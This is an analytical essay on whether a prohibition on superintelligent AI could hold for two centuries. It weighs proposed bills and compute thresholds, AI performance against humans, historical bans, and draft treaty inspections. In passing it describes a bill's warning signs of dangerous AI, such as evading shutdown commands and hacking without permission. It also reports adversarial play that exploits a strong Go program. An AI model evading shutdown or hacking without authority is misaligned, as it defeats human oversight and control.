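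Trump has shown little sign of sharing Miotti's fear. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that in the same speech he ordered his government to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that the term already had a technical meaning. He may have been talking about AI in general. Either way, his policy fits the remark. An executive order rules out compulsory licences for new models, and he rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control.

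His administration did agree to an incident hotline with China that month, and Vice President J. D. Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Trump's refusal is a serious obstacle to any ban before his term ends in January 2029. It matters less to a forecast for 2226, but a long prohibition would have to survive many leaders who, like him, don't believe in it.

### Deciding what to ban

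Nobody has built a superintelligence, so lawmakers have to define it in advance. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a wider definition from a summary of the American bill. The definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, the ban would also cover human-level AI.

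HK01 reports that the bill also forbids systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading a shutdown command, hacking without permission or improving themselves. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. The objection is fair, since the press release announcing the bill says that current models can hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI. Supporters could answer that this makes the law urgent, because it has to stop systems before they become superintelligent. But they would then be asking people to give up some of today's technology, which will be harder to win support for than a ban on something hypothetical.

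Lawmakers can avoid some of the vagueness by setting a numerical limit. The American bill sets the threshold for its pause at 10²⁵ training operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that, so the limit would cover many existing models. The limit would become a worse guide to ability as methods improved, so the bill requires the new department to adjust it every year. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity tracks ability more closely than training size does, but it doesn't measure whether people can control the model.

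Limits defined by comparison with people could also loosen over two centuries. OpenAI says its limits could rise as human capabilities grow. If better machines made people more capable, and the limits rose with them, AI could eventually far exceed the most capable people of 2026 without anyone breaking the rules.

### What would have to stay true for two centuries

Most of today's campaigners want to wait only until superintelligence is safe, so solving the safety problem could end the restraint. If researchers solve it in forty years, the 2025 statement's first condition will be met and the fear of extinction will fade with good reason. A prohibition based on that fear would last for centuries only if the problem stayed unsolved that long, or if people refused to believe that a sound solution worked.

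A different motive for restraint might last longer. Someone who believes that people should govern themselves and make their own discoveries would object even to a superintelligence that was proven perfectly safe. The demand for public consent allows for this objection, since voters can refuse for any reason. But they can also change their minds, and each generation would have to refuse again, including generations that had grown up with very capable AI and trusted it.

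Fear would also have to last beyond the lifetimes of the people who first felt it. The British parliamentarians acted three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alarm that spreads so quickly may also fade quickly, especially if the decade ends without a disaster. A successful ban would speed this up by preventing the incidents that keep people afraid. By 2126 hardly anyone would remember the attack on Hugging Face, and a politician could plausibly say that the danger had been exaggerated.

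The incentives to build superintelligence would remain during any period of restraint. Lord Hunt, who wants a moratorium, acknowledges that military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence. A government losing a war might accept a risk it would reject in peacetime, and an elderly ruler might accept the risk in the hope of a cure for ageing. Suppose ten governments could build superintelligence and each changed its leader every six years. Over two centuries, about 330 leaders would face the choice. If their decisions were independent, each would need to be about 99.8% likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all of them did.

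Their decisions wouldn't be fully independent. If building superintelligence came to seem as shameful as using slave labour, hardly any leader would seriously consider it, and the chance of all 330 holding back would be much better than calculated. A taboo that strong could keep a prohibition in place through many changes of government. But it would have to take hold in every country able to build superintelligence, and in 2026 the leaders of the country with the most advanced AI do not share it.

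## How far above human ability do the limits lie?

Restraint matters only if people could build superintelligence, and that depends on the headroom, or how far ability can rise above the human level. Nobody can measure headroom for intelligence as a whole, partly because intelligence may not be a single scale, so the evidence comes from particular kinds of task. When a machine beats the best people at a task, the headroom for that task must be at least as large as the machine's lead.

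### Games

The upper limit of skill in checkers is known exactly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues completed an 18-year project by proving that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, came close to playing without mistakes. He lost only a handful of games in more than forty years, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program by four wins to two, with 33 draws. However intelligent a machine was, it could play only slightly better than Tinsley, because a player who makes no mistakes can't lose.

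In chess, the limit lies much further above human ability. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating ever, 2,882, in 2014, and the best programs are now rated around 3,600. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other. Taken at face value, the gap means Carlsen at his best could expect about three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games.

Nobody has solved chess, but most experts expect perfect play to end in a draw. The best programs already draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers often make them start from unbalanced ones. If a perfect player won 2% of its games against the best current program and drew the rest, its rating would be only 7 points higher. Chess programs may therefore be close to the limit of chess ability, some 700 points above the best human.

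In Go, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then later played new ones instead. It won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minsu Shin and colleagues later studied 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after 2016 as players learned from the machines. In 2015, someone could easily have mistaken the long plateau for the limit of the game.

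### Mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős studied how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly one inch apart. Nine dots in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős found that a carefully spaced grid does slightly better when there are many dots, and he conjectured that no arrangement could beat it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that an OpenAI model proved him wrong in 2026. The model built a highly symmetrical grid in a higher dimension and projected it onto the page, like a shadow.

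Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to this standard. But the model used existing tools, and most experts had spent their time trying to prove Erdős right. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the mathematicians who checked the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. She thinks the model's advantage was that it followed a tedious path people had ignored. Daniel Litt of Toronto suspects that mathematics contains many more such overlooked answers. If so, machines could make a lot of progress just by working through tedious paths.

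A larger claim followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth motion can break down, with the speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that it can. The proof covers a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth force. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set the system to work on all six unsolved prize problems without expecting it to solve any.

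OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof has strong support but no official recognition yet. The company published a version checked in Lean, which makes a faulty step very unlikely, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported in September that nobody had independently verified the proof. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires a solution to remain in print for two years and win general acceptance. The institute therefore can't recognise the result before late 2028.

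The credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on a closely related problem, partly with OpenAI's own tools. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI began its effort after hearing about their progress and then used a similar method. OpenAI says it started because of rumours but never looked at their work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the company admits it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Whoever is right, the general approach came from people. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

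The dispute affects how original the machine's work was, but not how much of it there was. As many as 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, or up to a century of continuous work in under four days. Even if each agent reasoned no better than a good mathematician, no human team could have worked at that pace. Mathematics therefore offers good evidence that machines can exceed people in speed and numbers. The evidence that they can think of deeper ideas than people is weaker.

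### Persuasion

Researchers can measure whether an argument changes people's minds, though no program can check whether it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

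| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Even so, when the researchers estimated each person's average effect separately, nobody clearly beat the AI.

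In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.

The AI's lead came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, even when many of them were false.

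So the AI may argue no better than a champion debater, sentence for sentence. That tie doesn't limit how persuasive machines can be, since they can write faster than people. But it suggests that there is less room to improve on the quality of human arguments than the AI's overall lead implies. The changes in opinion also mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

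### Forecasting

AI systems caught up with very good human forecasters during 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the platform's seasonal cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest lasted only four months.

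Comparing AI with the best human forecasters is harder. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

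Matching the best people doesn't show that AI has much room to pass them, and comparisons with betting markets raise some doubt that it does. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market prices they received with the questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed paper from a little-known group, claims that two years of larger models didn't change this. But the same paper found that superforecasters added much more information than the models did, at least in the one round of human forecasts available. If that's right, the models were still doing worse than people can, so they can't have reached the limit of what anyone can know.

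Noise can still leave little room to improve on human forecasts. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and nothing anyone could learn beforehand would improve on that figure. A forecaster who always says 50% will average 0.50, and one who always says 60% will average 0.44. The best possible forecaster, who always says 70%, will average 0.42, so even a superintelligence could barely beat a competent person on questions like these.

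### What holds human experts back

People can easily mistake a human weakness for a limit of this kind. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) reviewed research on human expertise to see how much machines might improve on it. He recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found experts no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock then ran a tournament with shorter-range questions. Its superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 after a year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, and improved to 0.07 in the second year.

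The tournament asked about events months away, so Kahneman and Klein may still be right about predictions decades ahead. But on shorter-term questions, people could do better than the failure of ordinary experts had suggested. Weather forecasting was also mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and tools.

Experts also need feedback. Sotala cites a study by James Shanteau that lists chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters among the professions with good judgement, and parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those with poor judgement. An intelligence analyst may never learn whether she was right, and each case differs from the last. A machine in her job would face the same shortage of feedback, but it could study thousands of past cases at once and might learn more from each. It could also keep track of more at a time than people,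 who usually manage only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop.

Some limits on human ability come from biology, not from any limit on the value of intelligence. Sotala notes that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, that nerve signals are slow, and that wiring takes up a growing share of the brain as the number of cells increases. People also die, so after a scientist has spent perhaps 25 years learning and 40 working, a student has to start almost from the beginning, whereas engineers can copy a trained machine in full.

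Sotala sees no reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at exactly the level these accidents of biology allow. This is probably the best general argument that there is room for improvement above human ability, though Tinsley's record shows that it can fail for a particular task.

Studies of very able people support him to some extent. One followed people who had scored in the top 1% for ability when they were young. Among the top quarter, 7.5% later earned patents and 3% won tenure at a leading American university, compared with 3.8% and 0.4% of the bottom quarter. So differences in ability matter even among exceptional people. But universities have a limited number of permanent posts, and a small advantage can decide who gets one. We therefore can't infer from these figures how much better the top group's work was, let alone what would happen beyond the human range.

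### Do the gains carry over?

Someone who expects a low ceiling on intelligence can accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to most intellectual work. Machines most clearly lead in games and mathematics, where a program can check an answer, but it can't check a theory of history or a plan for a new industry.

Ord also warns that some measures of AI ability could rise forever without the system becoming as intelligent as a person. The research group METR tracks the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. That length could become infinite just because the system had stopped making mistakes on one kind of computer task. For example, a machine that goes from failing one task in a hundred to failing one in a million will last 10,000 times as long between failures, but its success rate will rise only from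 99% to 99.9999%. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

High average performance can also hide serious gaps. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, using a strategy that a much weaker player could easily beat. A strong amateur then learned the strategy and beat KataGo himself. A machine with gaps like this in every field might top all the usual tests and still fail when a rival set out to exploit them.

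Machines have also levelled off near human performance in some measured cases. In 2017 Microsoft's speech recognition system got about 5% of the words wrong in a standard set of recorded phone calls, roughly as many as professional transcribers. Four years later, IBM researchers had reduced the error rate only to about 4.3%. Some words are unclear on the recordings and some of the official transcripts are wrong, so no listener, however intelligent, could get a perfect score.

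In speech recognition and checkers, the best people were already close to perfect. When people succeed 95% of the time, a machine can't improve on them by more than five percentage points. People fail much more often at most of the work that would make superintelligence important. Scientists fail to cure most of the diseases they study, and most new businesses close within a decade or so. There could still be little room for improvement in such work, but only if most of those failures were unavoidable, which nobody has shown.

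### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence that the limits lie far above human ability would be machines that clearly outperformed the best people for years, in many fields where answers are hard to check. Forecasting offers some good tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI still trails superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An employee of one AI forecasting company thinks people are also still better at forecasting several years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to know.

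The opposite result would be machines repeatedly levelling off near the best human performance, even as their computing power and data kept growing. The evidence would be strongest in tasks where people often fail, because a plateau there couldn't be explained by people already being nearly perfect. It would also have to happen with several different designs, since a plateau in only one could be a temporary stall.

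Neither pattern has appeared clearly so far. AI matches or beats experts at persuasion and short-range forecasting, which are harder to check than chess moves, but its lead in persuasion depends on speed and its lead in forecasting is small or disputed. These results make it harder to believe in a ceiling low enough to prevent superintelligence, because they leave fewer kinds of work where such a ceiling could apply, but they don't show that machines can far exceed people at nearly everything.

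## How long have societies held back technologies they could have built?

If the limits of ability lie far above the human level, a delay of centuries may well depend on people choosing to stop short of them. The most direct evidence on whether such restraint could last two hundred years is how long it has lasted with other technologies. Nearly all of that evidence covers only decades. The best-known case of restraint lasting centuries, Japan's supposed abandonment of the gun, is largely a myth.

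### Valuable technologies that people left alone

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, collects cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology. It counts a case only if the actor might have expected to capture substantial value and held back because of harm that wouldn't directly affect the actor, such as danger to other people, so a company that drops a product for fear of bankruptcy doesn't qualify.

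AI Impacts investigated three cases. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without vaccine challenge trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic may have led to the loss of at least a trillion dollars and 100,000 lives. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Countries that turned against nuclear power lose perhaps $1–10 billion a year, and at least a thousand lives. For geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries don't do it because nobody has shown that the risks are small, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups prevents much of the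 research that could show this.

Of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, only geoengineering has stayed out of large-scale use everywhere. France went on building reactors after Italy banned them, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Restraint in some countries can make a technology rarer, but it doesn't delay the first use unless everyone joins in, and any delay to superintelligence would end as soon as someone built it.

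A bigger reason for doubt, which Korzekwa (2023) gives in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is that nobody knows who would have captured all this value. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else. Pfizer might have earned little more by finishing its vaccine two months sooner. So the temptation for any single actor may have been far smaller than the headline figures. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, which makes their temptation stronger.

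However, Korzekwa also found that restraint can get easier the longer it lasts. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, so a technology that hardly anyone uses stays expensive and unproven. Nuclear power became cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants, and costs then rose. Korzekwa is unsure whether the same would happen with AI, because developers may be able to make a system more dangerous without releasing it widely.

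Katja Grace, who also works at AI Impacts, uses a looser standard. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that seem to have progressed or spread far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include genetically modified food, human cloning and fracking. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that slowing a technology out of caution is common, and that economic pressure is weaker than people think.

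Grace also points out that restraint doesn't always require sacrifice. People don't eat sand, because they know it does them no good. If superintelligence would kill the people who made it, they would likewise have no reason to build it. This is true, but the argument only restrains people who believe in the danger. She also criticises the habit of treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless. That is a good reply to someone who dismisses a ten-year pause, but her examples don't show that restraint can last two hundred years, since hardly any of them are older than the Second World War.

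The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a longlist of about 160 candidate cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many need much more investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he describes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. He also describes how people in England didn't build mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Few other delays lasted that long, but this one was confined to England. The Dutch were using wind power to saw timber from the 1590s.

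Maas thinks historians underestimate restraint because abandoned weapon designs are less well known than the weapons that were built. He is probably right, but a list like his can also exaggerate how much restraint there was. For example, he attributes the early decline of electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, when poor batteries would explain much of it.

### Modern bans and their breaches

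The table gives the precedents that campaigners and sceptics cite most often, with durations counted to 2026.

| Technology | When it became feasible | Form of restraint | How long it has lasted | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1972–73 | Scientists' voluntary moratorium on some experiments, from July 1974 | About seven months, until safety rules replaced it | None known |
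| Biological weapons | By the 1940s | Treaty banning development and possession, in force from 1975 | 51 years | Secret Soviet programme, from the start until about 1992 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Treaty limiting them to five states, in force from 1970 | 56 years | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built them; North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb |
| Human reproductive cloning | Probably some time after 1996, when a cloned sheep was born | National bans and a non-binding UN declaration | 29 years | None confirmed |
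| Heritable gene editing | About 2015 | National laws and a statement by scientists in 2015 | Three years before the first breach | Gene-edited babies in China, 2018 |
| Solar geoengineering | Uncertain; first proposed in 1974 | Opposition from scientists and campaigners | 52 years | Small releases by a start-up since 2022 |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | 1543 | Licences and limits on production | Supposedly more than 200 years | People of every class kept guns |

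The recombinant-DNA moratorium began after researchers learned to join DNA from different species and some worried that they might create a new disease by accident. They stopped the riskiest experiments, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and then resumed work. The moratorium shows that scientists can stop voluntarily when the risk is unclear. But it was temporary, so it is weak evidence about how long a prohibition would last.

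The Biological Weapons Convention failed almost at once. The Soviet Union had helped draft the treaty and was one of its three depositary governments, but it secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who could have exposed the programme earlier.

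Nuclear non-proliferation has worked better than many people expected. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how many states have the bomb, and five states had already tested one when it came into force. A rule that limited superintelligence to nine countries, the number that now have nuclear weapons, wouldn't delay it at all.

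Human cloning is the clearest example of restraint. Researchers in China reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably possible, but nobody has produced a confirmed case. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never offered any proof. Restraint ended much sooner for heritable gene editing, which makes changes that a child can pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against editing babies survived, and may have become stronger, because it was still worth enforcing after three edited children had been born. A norm against building superintelligence might be impossible to restore after a single violation.

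### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the best candidate for a case of restraint that lasted centuries. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made better ones, and Kirkus Reviews, summarising the book, mentions a waterproof cover that let a matchlock fire in the rain. By 1575 guns had proved superior to swords. Yet after 1637, Perrin wrote, the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years, until Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853.

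Writers who follow Perrin usually give two reasons. Guns threatened the warrior class, since a peasant with a little training could kill a master swordsman, and they took the skill and beauty out of fighting. Perrin found the lesson hopeful and, in a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, offers Japan as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. His account spread widely among writers on arms control, and Maas's survey includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms.

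Japanese historians reject the account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out their case for English readers. The story often begins in 1588, when the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons. The first article of his order mentioned guns, but the second named only swords, and officials mostly enforced it as a ban on swords. The aim was to distinguish warriors, who could wear two swords, from everyone else. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to drive boar and deer from their crops.

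Surviving counts suggest that Japan had not given up guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors had 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his replacement gave them back in 1639.

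The Japanese largely gave up shooting each other. In 1610 the government threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also came to an unwritten understanding not to fire on each other. Protesters who brought guns to an uprising used them for signals, and a lord who shot at his own villagers risked losing his legitimacy among them. Villages kept registers of guns, and one took a gun from a man it judged selfish and gave it to someone more trustworthy. These arrangements worked fairly well until the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became armed outlaws.

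Perrin was partly right. The government controlled the main gunsmiths closely, and production fell. Smiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but about 500 a year by around 1700. Flintlocks, a better design, were known in Japan from 1643 but were never widely adopted. So gun technology barely changed for two centuries in a country with plenty of skilled craftsmen.

But peace explains that stagnation better than principle does. The Tokugawa family had defeated its last major rivals by 1615, and in the 1630s it closed the country to most foreigners. No lord needed better guns to survive, and none could easily have bought them. When foreign warships arrived, Japan rearmed. Restraint therefore lasted as long as one government had authority over every possible competitor and outsiders stayed away. A prohibition on superintelligence would need similar authority over every possible developer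 in the world. Even then, the comparison makes restraint look easier than it would be, because the Japanese already had guns and were deciding how to use them.

### What the lasting cases share

Restraint has lasted best where a technology offered states little advantage. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because it already had nuclear weapons, which were more dependable. Human cloning would give no government power over its rivals, and a cloned child would take twenty years to grow up. Nuclear weapons do give states a large advantage, and all five states that had tested them by 1970 still have them, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor. Superintelligence could offer a far greater advantage than any of these technologies, so in this respect it is most like nuclear weapons.

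Restraint is also easier to maintain when other people can detect violations. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that someone was releasing CFC-11, a gas that governments had agreed to phase out because it destroys the ozone layer. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The Soviet weapons programme was much harder to detect. An edited or cloned child looks like any other, and He Jiankui's experiment came to light partly because he wanted the credit. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine, though inspectors might find a way.

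People give up a technology more easily when they have a good substitute. Infertile couples can use ordinary IVF instead of cloning. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other gases, and American allies that gave up nuclear weapons could rely on American ones for protection. Less capable AI might be a good substitute for superintelligence in medicine and engineering, as Aguirre argues, but it would be a poor substitute for a government that feared its rival was building superintelligence. Improving the substitute may also shorten the remaining step to superintelligence.

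Moral revulsion helps sustain the bans on cloning and biological weapons, and it can deter people even when they would gain by cheating. But it doesn't always last. Many people found IVF repugnant before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and within a generation it was routine. Opposition to superintelligence rests more on fear than on disgust, and people who already use AI every day may find it hard to feel disgust at a smarter version. Scientists' taboos can also depend on a few individuals. For years, hardly any climate scientist published on solar geoengineering. The influential atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

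According to Maas, states found it easier to drop a weapon when it needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing they could sell along the way. By contrast, each new AI model can earn money that helps pay for the next. He also thinks it helped when a single institution controlled the work, whereas several companies in at least two countries are now competing to build the most capable AI.

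### What a clean record can prove

Bans on human cloning have held for almost thirty years against all these pressures, but that is weak evidence that a ban on superintelligence could last two centuries. By the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of happening in any one year is below 3/*n*. Thirty years without a breach therefore shows only that the annual failure rate is probably below about 10%. At a rate of 10%, the probability of going thirty years without a breach would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, which is low enough to rule out that rate with some confidence, but much lower rates are hard to exclude.

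A restraint has an even chance of lasting two centuries if its yearly risk of failure is 0.35%. To show that the risk is below that, we would need about 860 years (3/0.0035) without a failure. To show a 90% chance of lasting two centuries, we would need nearly 6,000 years, which is longer than writing has existed.

A ban's clean record is slight evidence that it will last. A ban with an annual failure rate of 0.35% has a 90% chance of surviving its first thirty years, and one with a rate of 2% has a 55% chance. Thirty years without a failure should therefore raise the odds that a ban is the stronger kind rather than the weaker by a factor of about 1.6. But the weaker ban would still almost certainly fail within two hundred years, so most of the uncertainty about whether a ban would last for centuries remains.

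Pooling several cases gives only about 37 years of observation, with three breaches. Twenty-nine bans that each held for thirty years would have supplied 870 years. The ban on cloning has gone 29 years without a breach, and the DNA moratorium adds seven months. The ban on gene editing was first breached after three years, and the ban on biological weapons was breached immediately. Nuclear non-proliferation lasted four years, if India's 1974 test counts even though India had never joined the treaty. The pooled breach rate is 8% a year, which would give a ban an even chance of failing within about eight years.

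That figure shouldn't be given much weight either, since leaving out the two kinds of weapon lowers it to about 3%. Any pooled figure depends on the assumption that the cases share a failure rate, and there is little reason to think that a ban on cloning and a ban on nuclear weapons do. The cases also aren't independent, because the same few governments enforce most of the restrictions, and scientists who debated gene editing in 2015 looked back to Asilomar. Some breaches may still be secret, as the Soviet one was for years, and other cases of restraint may be missing because nobody noticed them.

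Even with perfect records, we would know little about how well bans hold after 150 years, because hardly any are that old. If we could follow twenty-nine bans for thirty years each, we would still learn only about their first thirty years. The first modern international agreement against a weapon, an 1868 declaration that outlawed small exploding bullets in war, is not yet 160 years old.

History also can't prove that a two-century prohibition is impossible, because no modern global ban has had two hundred years in which to succeed. The breaches also happened under particular conditions. Soviet leaders could cheat because nobody inspected their laboratories, and India never promised not to build a bomb. A treaty that covered every capable state and had strong inspections could fail much less often.

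The people who broke these bans did not expect to die as a result, either. Soviet scientists thought they could keep anthrax inside the plant, and He Jiankui thought he was protecting children from HIV. If every government agreed with Miotti that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, they would all have a reason to hold back that was missing from earlier bans. We cannot judge from these precedents how long that belief would last, because no society has yet faced a technology it believed nobody could survive building.

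## Could a ban outlast cheaper chips and better algorithms?

A treaty with strong inspections might last longer than earlier bans did, but it would become harder to enforce each year as chips get cheaper and developers find ways to reach a given level of AI ability with less computation. Inspectors could enforce a ban at first by watching large data centres, but eventually they might have to watch every home computer.

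### What a treaty would require

Draft treaties go back at least to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft gives a number for nearly every limit.

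The draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation to train a new AI model, or more than 10²³ to retrain an existing one. Any training run above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times that much computation.

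Owners would also have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it at a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unregistered clusters would be a slow way to cheat. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. That is feasible for now because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. At registered sites, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and visits to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

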